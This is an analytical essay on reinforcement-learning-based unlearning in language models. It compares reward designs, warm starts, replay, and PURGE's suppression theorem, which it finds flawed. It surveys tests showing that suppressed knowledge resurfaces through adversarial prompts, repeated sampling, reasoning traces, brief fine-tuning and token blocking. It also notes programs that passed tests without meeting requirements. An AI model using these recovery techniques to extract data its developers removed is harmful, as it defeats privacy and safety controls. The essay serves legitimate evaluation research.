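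The rubric probably failed more often because fewer answers can score well on it. Under the word-list reward, an occasional "I'm not sure" is enough for a group to provide a training signal. The rubric gives zero to detected refusals and to anything that leaks, so a group needs a rarer answer that neither leaks nor is detected as a refusal.

Balbastre and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate more of their probability on answers about the target. Their audit of the original models can't confirm this, because they checked only each model's most likely answer, which leaked nearly every time at every size. That check can't distinguish a model that gives a clean answer once in 50 samples from one that does so once in a million. The share of active groups measures this difference better.

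Pilot runs with the word-list reward at 3B and 7B also tried groups of 16 and 32, but training still didn't work. If the leak rate was the same on every question and the same 5% rule applied, failure at 32 completions implies a leak rate above 99.8%, or fewer than one clean answer in 600. Or the models may have given clean answers to a few questions and none to the rest. The published results don't show which explanation is right, but neither gives much reason to expect that groups of 64 would have worked.

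### What the warm-up changes

In a warm start, supervised training first makes the missing answers more common. Balbastre and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the questions on each target and had a language model answer them. They told it to move to a neighboring subject and write four to six useful sentences, without refusing or mentioning the target, its works or its influence. They then trained the model undergoing unlearning on these replies.

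The warm-up ended once more than 10% of sampled completions earned the rubric's full reward. If that share is the same for every question, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one such answer is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%.$$

The stopping rule therefore almost guarantees that the rubric will provide a signal when GRPO begins. All 160 warm-start runs learned, compared with 68 of the 160 cold starts. The true share of full-reward answers may have been somewhat below 10% during GRPO, because the warm-up program cut off completions at 128 tokens, while GRPO allowed 256, and longer completions have more room for a leak.

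Leakage after the warm-up rose with model size, from 55% for the smallest model to 80%, 89% and 98% for the larger ones. But a model can begin to produce answers that earn the reward without changing its usual behavior. The 7B model's most likely answer still leaked on almost every question, yet more than a tenth of its sampled answers qualified for the rubric's full reward, and GRPO could make those more common.

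This starting point favors the rubric. A fairer comparison of the four rewards would warm up the model on a mixture of refusals, claims of ignorance and broad-topic answers, and stop when all four rewards produced similar shares of active groups. RULE's starting point also favors its own reward, because RULE trains the model to refuse before rewarding refusals.

A warm-up also requires the developer to produce examples of good replies, which reinforcement learning would otherwise not need, although a few dozen per target may be enough.

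### Training amplifies what the model already does

The starting model can affect the result as much as the reward does. The table shows the results of training two starting models with the same anti-refusal reward. Each number is the median percentage of audited answers across ten targets.

| Anti-refusal reward | Refusal or avoidance | Helpful on broad topic | Semantic leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
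| 0.5B, cold start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5B, warm start | 20 | 91 | 58 |
| 1.5B, cold start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5B, warm start | 38 | 98 | 31 |

From a cold start, a reward designed to prevent refusals usually produced nothing else. The original models probably had very few useful answers without a listed word, so the alternatives to leaking were mostly refusals and policy statements. Training reinforces even a penalized refusal when the rest of the group leaks. After the warm-up, useful answers were available to compete with the refusals, and training made those more common instead. (The 0.5B cold starts varied a lot. The upper quartile for leakage was 77%, so some targets escaped the collapse and kept leaking.)

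GRPO can make a behavior dominant even if it is uncommon at the start. For the median target, the original 0.5B model refused or evaded none of the audited questions, but after a cold start with the word-list reward, it refused or evaded all of them. Such answers must have appeared in the samples often enough for GRPO to reinforce them, even though they were never the original model's most likely answer.

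Training may reinforce a model's common behaviors even when the reward doesn't favor them. Balbastre and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that GRPO can amplify behavior that is already likely, even when the reward has little to do with the task.

The clip provides one possible mechanism. Suppose rewards are random, so training pushes each token's probability up as often as down. If a token starts at a probability of 0.9, the ratio of its new probability to its old one can't exceed 1.11, so it never reaches the upper limit of 1.2. The clip therefore cuts off only the downward pushes, once the probability falls to 0.72, and on average the token becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both limits, so it doesn't have the same advantage. Balbastre and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch, so the clip could have affected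 the second step.

So in unlearning, a higher reward after training is weak evidence that the reward taught the model what the developer wanted. Training the same model with random rewards would show how much of the change comes from its existing tendencies.

### Replaying the groups with low rewards

Ordinary GRPO also wastes rare good answers, because it discards each batch after one or a few gradient steps. ReRULE, the replay method in *Replay What Matters*, is meant to reduce this waste.

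During the reinforcement-learning stage, ReRULE stores the completions of every group whose average reward is below a threshold. Once it has stored enough groups and training has passed a set number of steps, it follows each update on fresh completions with a second update on stored groups. The stored completions come from an older version of the model, so ReRULE weights them by a clipped probability ratio, much as GRPO does within a batch. ReRULE doesn't have to generate these completions again, and total training time rose by only about 4% to 11%.

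Replay can't help with a group in which every answer scores zero, because all the advantages are zero and reweighting leaves them at zero. It is useful for groups with a rare success. If one answer in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125, which is below the main threshold of 0.4. ReRULE would store this group and could reinforce the good answer several times.

The paper says a threshold of 0.4 stores only cases with a reward of 0, but this doesn't match its algorithm, which uses the group's average reward. If the buffer contained only groups whose rewards were all 0, replay would have no effect. A simple improvement would be to store only active groups.

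The clearest gain was on MUSE-Books, the benchmark about forgetting Harry Potter. With Llama 2 7B, ReRULE raised the retention score from 46.3 to 56.2, while verbatim recall stayed at 0 and the score on questions about the books stayed at 1.4. When the buffer stored random groups instead, retention was 46.3, the same as without replay, which is good evidence that choosing groups with low rewards matters. With higher thresholds, the buffer also stored easier prompts, retention scores were 52.3 and 53.7, and some verbatim recall returned.

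But the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues originally reported a retention score of 55.6 for RULE with the same model and benchmark, almost as high as ReRULE's. Replay may therefore have made up for a loss specific to the new run of RULE, rather than improved on the best RULE can do.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On RWKU with Llama 3 8B, the forget score improved from 27.7 to 24.2 and neighbor knowledge was almost unchanged, at 74.1 compared with 73.7, but the grader's helpfulness score for answers about the target fell from 71.9 to 56.3. On the smallest split of TOFU, forget quality was identical and utility was slightly lower. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of hard prompts, since 47.5% of TOFU cases fell below the threshold early in training, compared with 67.5% on MUSE-Books.

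ReRULE keeps RULE's supervised refusal stage, so it doesn't test whether replay could make training work from a cold start. If a run had a few active groups, replay might help the model learn more from each one, but it would have nothing useful to store if there were none.

### PURGE's suppression theorem

The PURGE paper includes a theorem that would seem to rule out failures of this kind. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model leaks on a training question after $t$ updates. For GRPO, Zaradoukas and colleagues state the corollary

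$$p_T \le (1-\eta\varepsilon)^T p_0,$$

where $T$ is the number of updates, $\eta$ is the size of each policy update and $\varepsilon$ is the width of the clip. Since $1-\eta\varepsilon$ is less than 1, leakage would shrink toward zero by at least a fixed percentage per update.

Zaradoukas and colleagues assume in their proof that every leaking answer loses at least a fraction $\eta\varepsilon$ of its probability each time. They say that the zero reward and the clip guarantee this, but they don't derive it, and it's false in general. A model that always leaks is a counterexample. Every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0, and the model stays at $p_t = 1$ forever, although the corollary implies that its leakage would approach zero. The failed cold starts at 3B and 7B are probably close to this case.

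The clip can't guarantee a minimum reduction, because it only limits the incentive for large ones. It has no effect when there is only one gradient step per batch.

#### How the rate of forgetting depends on the leak rate

A simple model shows how far the real rate can be from a fixed percentage. Suppose that the model's only choice is whether to leak, and that one number, the log-odds of leaking, controls this choice. If $k$ of the $G$ answers leak, then adding up the pushes from all the answers and dividing by $G$ gives a total push on the log-odds of

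$$-\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

which is minus the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a small step size $s$, the fraction of the leak probability that disappears in an average update is $s(1-p)$ times the average standard deviation. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Leak rate | Active groups | Fraction of leak probability lost per update |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.0000026 $s$ |
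| 98% | 15% | 0.0010 $s$ |
| 50% | 99% | 0.23 $s$ |
| 2% | 15% | 0.049 $s$ |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.0026 $s$ |

The proof needs one positive minimum that holds for all of these rows. In this model, progress is almost 90,000 times slower at a leak rate of 99.9% than at 50%. It slows again near the end, because most groups contain no leak to penalize. Once leaks are rare, each halving of the leak rate takes about twice as many updates as the previous one, whereas the corollary implies that a fixed number is always enough. Real models have many more parameters and use optimizers that rescale the updates, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but the lack of signal at both extremes will.

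#### What the formula predicts

It's hard to calculate the theorem's prediction for PURGE itself. The paper's table of learning rates covers only the comparison methods, with values from $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. As an illustration, take the largest of these, along with the follow-up's clip width of 0.2 and its 1,500 steps. The corollary then gives

$$(1 - 5 \times 10^{-6} \times 0.2)^{1500} \approx 0.9985.$$

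It therefore guarantees a reduction in leakage of only 0.15%, and about 693,000 updates would be needed to guarantee a reduction by half.

PURGE's algorithm also uses $\eta$ for the number of gradient steps per batch. If $\eta = 1$, the factor is 0.8 per update, and leakage would fall below 1% within 21 updates. But the paper's reward curves rise steadily throughout training, and in the follow-up the binary reward was still improving the forget scores long after step 100. The guarantee therefore doesn't fit the results if $\eta$ is the number of gradient steps, and it guarantees very little under the other meaning.

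#### The version with mixing

The main theorem describes a slightly different procedure. After each update, it mixes the new policy with a fraction $\alpha$ of the original one, which leaks with probability $p_*$:

$$p_{t+1} \le (1-\alpha)(1-\eta\varepsilon)\,p_t + \alpha\, p_*.$$

GRPO doesn't mix policies in this way, but Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that the KL penalty, noisy rewards and small groups have a similar effect. They use the theorem to explain why some leakage remains after training.

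For many updates, their final bound becomes $p_\infty \le p_*$, which allows the unlearned model to leak as often as the original. The bound is this weak partly because the proof drops the factor $1-\eta\varepsilon$ when it adds up the contributions from mixing. Keeping it gives

$$p_\infty \le \frac{\alpha\, p_*}{1-(1-\alpha)(1-\eta\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, this limit is about 5% of the original leak rate when $\eta\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 99.99% when $\eta\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. The improved formula doesn't fix the theorem because it still depends on the false assumption about every leaking answer.

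Zaradoukas and colleagues count the theorem as confirmed whenever the reward is higher after training. A higher reward shows only that leakage on the training questions fell. In their main comparison, gradient ascent, NPO and refusal tuning also lowered all three forget scores, so a similar check would count the theorem as confirmed for methods it doesn't describe.

Small groups can explain the remaining leakage without any mixing. At a leak rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of eight-answer groups contain a leak, so training rarely penalizes one.

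## Suppressed answers and removed knowledge

Suppose that training does bring the leak rate to zero, so that every sampled answer about Stephen King earns the full reward. The model may have lost the facts, or it may have kept them and stopped saying them. The case for doubting that it has lost them goes as follows:

1. The reward depends only on the text that the model generates for the training prompts.
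2. Models with very different internal states can generate the same text for those prompts.
3. So a perfect reward doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

The first premise is true by design for all the rewards described so far. Zhao and colleagues' work on algorithms gives an example of the second. They blocked a model from generating the tokens that begin an algorithm's name, without changing any parameters. With "Dijkstra" blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still wrote a working version of Dijkstra's algorithm in 93% of trials. A reward based on searching for the name would probably not have penalized these answers.

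The argument shows only that the reward can't be used to tell whether the knowledge is still there. But GRPO gives some reason to expect suppression. Once all the answers in a group avoid the target, the reward stops changing the model, so it doesn't train the model to do more than avoid the target. Zaradoukas and colleagues say it's unclear whether PURGE erases knowledge or only makes it hard to retrieve, and Balbastre and colleagues note that most practical methods don't prove deletion from the parameters.

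### When suppression is enough

Some developers don't need removal. If a company keeps its model's weights private and people ask its chatbot ordinary questions, a patient whose diagnosis the chatbot never reveals is protected, whatever the parameters contain. This seems right to me as far as it goes, though

 an output filter may then do the same job more cheaply than training.

Suppression is not enough in several common situations. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can read the model's probabilities or train it further. Even if the weights are private, a user can ask the same question hundreds of times, and a customer who is allowed to fine-tune the model can change its parameters. The developer's own later training could also bring the knowledge back by accident. A person who asks a company to delete her data may be entitled to more than having the model leave it out of its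 answers.

Reasoning models add another problem, because their reasoning may contain information that their answers omit. Zaradoukas and colleagues give the example of a model prompted to forget Stephen King. When asked who wrote *The Shining*, the model answers that it has no information about the author, but it names King in its reasoning.

### Six tests, from weaker to stronger

Tests of whether knowledge has been removed differ in how much access the tester has to the model. The weakest vary only the prompt, and the strongest change the parameters or examine the model's internal activity. Much of the evidence from the strongest tests comes from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covers methods that don't use reinforcement learning. An exception is HFRU, a GRPO-based method for models that take images, introduced in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement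 Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | What a model can pass it with | Reward-trained models tested | Other methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased and adversarial prompts | Knowledge that other prompts would reveal | PURGE, RULE, the four rewards of Balbastre and colleagues | Gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning |
| Repeated sampling | Answers too rare to appear in the samples | The algorithm models of Zhao and colleagues | The methods in *Leak@k* |
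| Membership inference | Facts that barely affect the loss on a passage | PURGE, DareU | Gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning |
| Comparison with a retrained model | Differences that the test questions miss | PURGE, DareU | NPO, SimNPO |
| Brief retraining | Knowledge that takes longer to restore | Neither PURGE nor the algorithm models | Gradient ascent, NPO, random labels |
| Internal representations | Knowledge in a form that the tool can't read | HFRU | Gradient ascent, NPO, random labels |

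The order is only a rough guide, because a model can fail an easy test and pass a harder one, for example if the harder one uses a poor measure.

### Adversarial prompts

After PURGE training, Phi-3 Mini scored lower (better) than the original model on eight of RWKU's nine types of adversarial prompt. If each type were equally likely to improve or worsen, eight or more would improve about 2% of the time. The types share the same targets, so they aren't independent, but the improvement is probably real.

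The nine types together still drew out about 80% as much of the reference answers after PURGE as before it, so Zaradoukas and colleagues go too far in calling PURGE robust against these eight attacks. A prompt telling the model to forget did about as well without changing any parameters, so suppression alone can produce an improvement of this size.

Some of the attack questions are also poor tests of knowledge. One asks which of three awards King has not received, and the correct answer is the Nobel Prize in Literature. Someone who had never heard of King might well guess this, because few writers have won it.

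The wording of wrong answers can be more informative than the scores about whether knowledge was removed. In reply to two different prompts, the PURGE-trained model gave the title of Marie Osmond's debut single as "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses". A model with no trace of the real title would be very unlikely to come so close.

Other answers look more like real ignorance. The model called Cindy Crawford's beauty line "Crawford Cosmetics", which anyone could make up from her name. It also said she appeared in the opening credits of *Back to the Future*, a reasonable guess because the question mentioned a Michael J. Fox film. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common each kind of answer is, but they suggest that PURGE didn't affect all facts in the same way.

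### Repeated sampling

A low leak rate gives little protection against a user who keeps asking. If a model leaks on 2% of its answers to a question and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 50 samples is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

In 200 samples, it is 98%.

This assumes every question has the same leak rate. If one question in 50 always leaks and the others never do, the average is also 2%, but asking again reveals nothing new. For a given average, the share of questions that leak within 50 samples is highest when all the rates are equal, so 64% is an upper limit.

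Single-answer tests, such as the audit by Balbastre and colleagues, can't distinguish these cases. Even where the audit found only one leaking answer in 60, the model could still occasionally leak the answer to any of the other 59 questions if sampled repeatedly. Since GRPO slows down once leaks are rare, it may leave enough of them for resampling to find easily.

*Leak@k* criticizes unlearning research for relying on the most likely answer. It also criticizes an earlier study that drew several samples but averaged the leakage over them, which hides how the risk grows with each attempt. It concludes that unlearning does not make language models forget when they sample their answers (probabilistic decoding).

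One of its examples suggests why. The sensitive answer includes the tokens "1", "3" and "years". Once the model happens to sample "1", it becomes much more confident about "3" and "years". Suppose that "1" has a probability of 2% and that each of the next two tokens then has a probability of 95%. The whole answer appears with probability

$$0.02 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 1.8\%.$$

If the model had lost the fact and picked the second digit at random, the answer would appear only about 0.2% of the time. In the first case, training has made the beginning of the answer unlikely and left the rest intact.

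Making a model more deterministic also reduces leaks under sampling, and the earlier study proposed adding a term to NPO for this purpose. *Leak@k* disagrees with this approach, arguing that a model should keep its outputs varied while never sampling the sensitive tokens. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent shallow forgetting during training by making every answer to a forget prompt start with "Okay, I remember it:", so the model couldn't earn the reward just by opening with a refusal.

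### Membership inference

RWKU's membership inference test uses the model's loss on whole passages. Forgetting should raise the loss on text about the target but not on unrelated text. The table gives totals over 20 targets for Phi-3 Mini.

| | Passages about the target | Unrelated passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.04 | 38.66 | 1.38 |
| Prompt to forget | 43.59 | 45.10 | −1.51 |
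| Gradient ascent | 40.25 | 38.73 | 1.52 |
| Refusal tuning | 40.02 | 38.64 | 1.38 |
| NPO | 44.75 | 39.50 | 5.25 |
| PURGE | 40.26 | 38.64 | 1.62 |

PURGE raised the loss on target passages by about 0.5%, compared with 12% for NPO. Zaradoukas and colleagues describe PURGE's result as effective unlearning, but the model still predicts text about the targets almost as well as before. The unrelated passages matter because prompting the model to forget also raised the loss on target passages, but raised it even more on everything else.

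PURGE may have removed some knowledge despite the small change. Most words in a biography are ordinary, so forgetting a few names might barely affect the average loss. PURGE also trains on answers to questions, whereas NPO directly lowers the probability of long texts about the target, which resemble the test passages. Even so, someone with access to the probabilities could probably still tell that the model had learned about these people. DareU had a similar weakness on scientific abstracts, where a membership inference attack remained almost as accurate as before.

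### Comparison with a retrained model

On TOFU, PURGE raised forget quality from $1.88 \times 10^{-22}$ to $1.12 \times 10^{-19}$, compared with 1 for the retrained model. PURGE and every other method tested scored far below 0.05.

PURGE's p-value rose almost 600-fold, but p-values this small exaggerate the change. For two samples of 400 questions each, the size of TOFU's largest split, a largest gap of $D$ between the two distributions gives a p-value of roughly

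$$2e^{-400D^2}.$$

If PURGE used that split, the gap shrank from about 0.36 to 0.33. The p-value would exceed 0.05 only if the gap were below about 0.10.

The average truth ratio shows a similar pattern. It was 0.475 before unlearning and 0.627 for the retrained model. PURGE raised it to 0.484, about 6% of the way to the retrained model's value, while NPO moved it about 41% of the way. AltPO, which had the best forget quality, overshot that value at 0.652, and this difference is also detectable.

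The PURGE appendix also includes a theorem that the average loss during training approaches that of a retrained model, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. Zaradoukas and colleagues interpret this as a guarantee about the tasks that the model should keep. Such a guarantee can't show forgetting, because a model that has forgotten nothing can do just as well on those tasks. On TOFU, for example, utility was 0.599 before unlearning and 0.591 for the retrained model. The proof also assumes that training includes a loss on retained tasks, which PURGE's objective lacks.

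### Forgetting in larger models

PURGE left higher forget scores in larger Qwen2.5 models, but those models may simply have known more about the targets to begin with.

Balbastre and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting each model's original score. With a warm start, all four rewards lowered RWKU's forget score by less at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, and the difference was largest for the refusal reward. Training was limited to 150 steps at both sizes, so the larger model might have caught up with more training. Still, results from small models may overstate how well these methods work on larger ones.

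### Brief retraining

If a little further training restores an answer, unlearning probably left much of the knowledge in place. Xu and colleagues tested this on Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO, training on random labels, and variants that protect retained material. They trained the models to forget arXiv abstracts, computer code or mathematics, then briefly fine-tuned them. The table shows how accurately Yi-6B predicted the forgotten and retained text, in percent. Before unlearning, it scored 78.9 on the text to be forgotten and 65.5 on the text to be retained.

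| Method, requests and learning rate | Forgotten text after unlearning | Forgotten text after retraining | Retained text after unlearning | Retained text after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 1 request, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 65.4 | 76.6 | 54.0 | 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| NPO, 100 requests, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
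| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO, 100 requests, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

At the lower learning rates, even a model that seemed to have lost nearly everything recovered, which Xu and colleagues call reversible forgetting. At the highest rate, gradient ascent caused lasting damage, but it also destroyed knowledge the model should have kept. In the settings they tested on Yi-6B, none of the six methods permanently removed the text to be forgotten while preserving the text to be retained.

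A model that recovers the forgotten text after retraining may have learned it again, so the recovery isn't the best evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed. In the single-request experiments, the researchers retrained on the entire forget set. After 100 requests and retraining, NPO's accuracy on the forgotten text was 82.7%, higher than before unlearning, so the retraining must have taught the model something. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen the text, and comparing how fast the two improve, would be a useful control.

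Xu and colleagues report that brief fine-tuning can restore a model's original behavior even when the data is unrelated to the forgotten text. This is harder to explain as new learning than recovery after retraining on the forgotten text itself. It is also a concern for developers who plan to update a model after unlearning, since an ordinary update might undo the unlearning.

Reward-trained models would probably recover as easily, because forgetting was most reversible when unlearning changed the model only slightly, and GRPO with a word list often makes small changes. This is still a prediction, because Zaradoukas and colleagues didn't retrain their models. They have published the PURGE-trained versions, so anyone could run the test with modest resources.

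### Internal representations

Xu and colleagues also compared the activity inside each layer before and after unlearning. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, and also checked whether the main directions in which a layer's activity varies had changed. These patterns stayed largely intact in the reversible cases but shifted substantially across the layers in the irreversible ones.

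Their theoretical analysis explains how a model can fail every question yet still keep this structure. A small change near the output layer can make the model choose the wrong words without changing the features that earlier layers compute. Retraining then only has to repair the word choice.

These tools are better at detecting broad damage than the loss of one fact. Forgetting a single pen name would barely change the overall pattern, so high similarity doesn't show that the model still knows the name. A researcher would need a tool aimed at that fact, such as a small classifier trained to predict the name from the model's activity.

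### Faces that a model recognizes but doesn't name

Models that take images offer a more direct way to separate recognizing something from naming it. A vision encoder turns the picture into features, and a language decoder turns the features into words. Jia and colleagues argue that training the decoder teaches the model to avoid a name but leaves the encoder's knowledge intact. The model may refuse to name the football manager Alex Ferguson in a photograph, yet answer "yes" when asked whether the man is Alex Ferguson.

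HFRU therefore freezes the decoder and trains only the encoder. It first runs supervised training on captions that replace the target with another word, so a picture of a dog is described as a rabbit. It then runs GRPO with five answers per prompt. The reward subtracts points for each use of the target word or a synonym and adds points for a correct broader term, such as "animal" for a dog. For retained images, an answer scores 1 if it contains the right keyword and 0 otherwise.

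The table shows Qwen2.5-VL 3B's results on faces. The first two columns give the percentage of answers that avoided naming or confirming a person the model should forget. The other two give the percentage that correctly named or confirmed other people.

| | Forgotten: not named | Forgotten: not confirmed | Others: named | Others: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.3 | 1.3 | 80.6 | 99.3 |
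| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 |
| NPO | 98.7 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 98.9 |
| HFRU, GRPO only | 99.7 | 50.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| HFRU, both stages | 99.7 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

After NPO, the model almost never named the forgotten people but still confirmed their identity nearly every time. This fits the argument, but a model that tends to say "yes" would get the same scores unless the test also included wrong names.

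The row for HFRU with GRPO only is the most relevant to reward-based unlearning. Measured by the names it gave, this model had forgotten the faces almost perfectly, and it still recognized other people. But it confirmed the forgotten identities about half the time, so the word-based reward left much of the recognition in place, even though training changed only the encoder. Adding the supervised stage reduced the confirmations to 4%.

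Jia and colleagues trained both the encoder and the decoder for most of the comparison methods, including NPO. When they trained every parameter in HFRU too, forgetting got much worse on yes-or-no questions. They suggest that the decoder offers a shortcut, since changing word choice is easier than changing how the model represents images. This evidence about the decoder is indirect because neither comparison trains it alone.

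Jia and colleagues also used an image generator to reconstruct images from the activity in the model's final layer. The forgotten object was still visible in the reconstructions after most of the comparison methods, but not after HFRU. These images are only illustrations, because the generator can add details that weren't in that activity.

Even if HFRU succeeded completely, it would remove only part of the knowledge. HFRU leaves the decoder unchanged, and questions without an image never pass through the vision encoder. The model could lose the ability to recognize Ferguson's face and still retain everything it learned about him from text.

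### Algorithms that come back

Algorithms are a harder case because a model can work one out without remembering it. If a model produces an algorithm it was trained to forget, it may have either reinvented the algorithm or retained it. Zhao and colleagues wanted to study reinvention, and their results show how difficult it is to tell the two apart.

The researchers trained three models to forget each of 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, using a judge that rewarded readable answers that didn't disclose the algorithm. To create refusals for the supervised stage, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, so the model truthfully replied that it didn't know the made-up algorithm. They then put the real name back. The forget prompts included questions about what a named algorithm is used for and questions about which algorithm solves a given problem.

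On about 50 test questions per algorithm, a judge found no knowledge of the target in 90% to 96% of answers on average. The judge's instructions were lenient, because an answer also counted as forgetting if it contained too little information to tell. The models kept most of their general ability, although Gemma 4 12B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2 to 68.0.

The researchers then asked each model to invent a method for a programming problem with a time limit set so that slower algorithms would fail. The model could run code and had up to 20 rounds. After a failed submission, the same model, acting as a verifier, explained what was wrong. Each condition had 128 trials. The table shows the average percentage of trials that succeeded.

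| | Original model, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without hints. Zero successes in 128 trials doesn't prove that a model can never recover an algorithm, since a model with a 2.3% success rate would still fail all 128 trials about 5% of the time.

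Success with the step-by-step hints is weak evidence that a model remembers the algorithm. The hint for Strassen's method of multiplying matrices lists all seven products that the algorithm computes, so a model that had never encountered the method could follow it. The general hints also give away a lot. The one for Dijkstra's algorithm includes the central idea, which is to pick the nearest unvisited point and use it to update the distances to its neighbors.

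#### What the controls show

Zhao and colleagues checked every accepted program by hand, because some passed the tests without meeting the requirements. One program for finding the majority element in a list tried only 64 positions chosen by a fixed formula. They didn't count it because it would fail on some lists. They also varied the verifier for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The average recovery rate was 20.5% without feedback, 30.1% with the model's own feedback and 36.6% with a stronger model's. The model recovered half of the algorithms in all three cases, so feedback made success more frequent but didn't help the model recover any new algorithms.

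The most revealing control blocked algorithm names in the original models. This lowered recovery by 23 percentage points on average across four models, including two with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The next table compares this control with unlearning for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, without hints. The last column is the percentage of test answers in which the judge found no knowledge of the algorithm after unlearning.

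| Algorithm | Original | Names blocked | Unlearned | Judged forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighboring numbers) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Huffman (compact codes for symbols) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| Moore vote (majority element) | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| KMP (finding a word in a text) | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Stoer–Wagner (cheapest cut of a network) | 69.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
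| Pollard's rho (factors of a number) | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Blocking the names of the Stoer–Wagner and Pollard's rho algorithms reduced their recovery to zero without changing any of the model's parameters. A model can therefore have a recovery rate of zero and still hold all the knowledge. It may need to write an algorithm's name before it can recall the rest. Weaker reasoning could also explain part of the drop, because the blocked tokens appear in other words too. Average scores across the four models fell by 3.7 points on a programming test and 6.0 points on a mathematics test.

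For KMP and Moore vote, blocking the algorithms' names had no effect, but unlearning reduced recovery to zero. Training must therefore have done more than remove the names as a cue. It may have removed knowledge of how the algorithms work or taught the model to avoid the ideas behind them.

The model may well have learned to avoid the algorithm rather than forget it, because training penalized reinvention along with recall. The judge marked a correct description of the algorithm as disclosure even when the model presented it as a fresh derivation. In one failed attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, the model considered processing points in order of their current distance, which is the right idea, but dismissed it as part of Prim's algorithm, a similar method for a different problem. On some training prompts, the model would have earned no reward for saying that a priority queue could solve the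 shortest-path problem.

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent, because they reason that any leftover knowledge can only help. If training also discouraged the right ideas, the true ability could be higher. They point out that they excluded the programming problems from the unlearning data and that hints restored much of the performance, which makes a general refusal to solve such problems unlikely. This doesn't rule out that the models avoid one particular idea, because the hint supplies that idea.

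The models recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms without hints and none of the six harder ones that had a difficulty rating. This pattern fits both reinvention and recall, because harder algorithms are more difficult to invent but probably also rarer in the training data and more difficult to recall without a name. A model trained from scratch without the algorithm would help distinguish the two explanations. If it succeeded as often as the unlearned model, reinvention would be a good explanation. Zhao and colleagues had no such model because of the cost, and they trained each combination of model and algorithm only once.

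The distinction may not matter much to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had a perfect score on the forgetting test for Kadane's algorithm and then produced the algorithm in 96% of trials, so the capability was available either way. Private facts are different, because nobody can work out from first principles that Stephen King published as Richard Bachman. If a model that seemed to have forgotten the name produces it again without a hint, it almost certainly never lost it.
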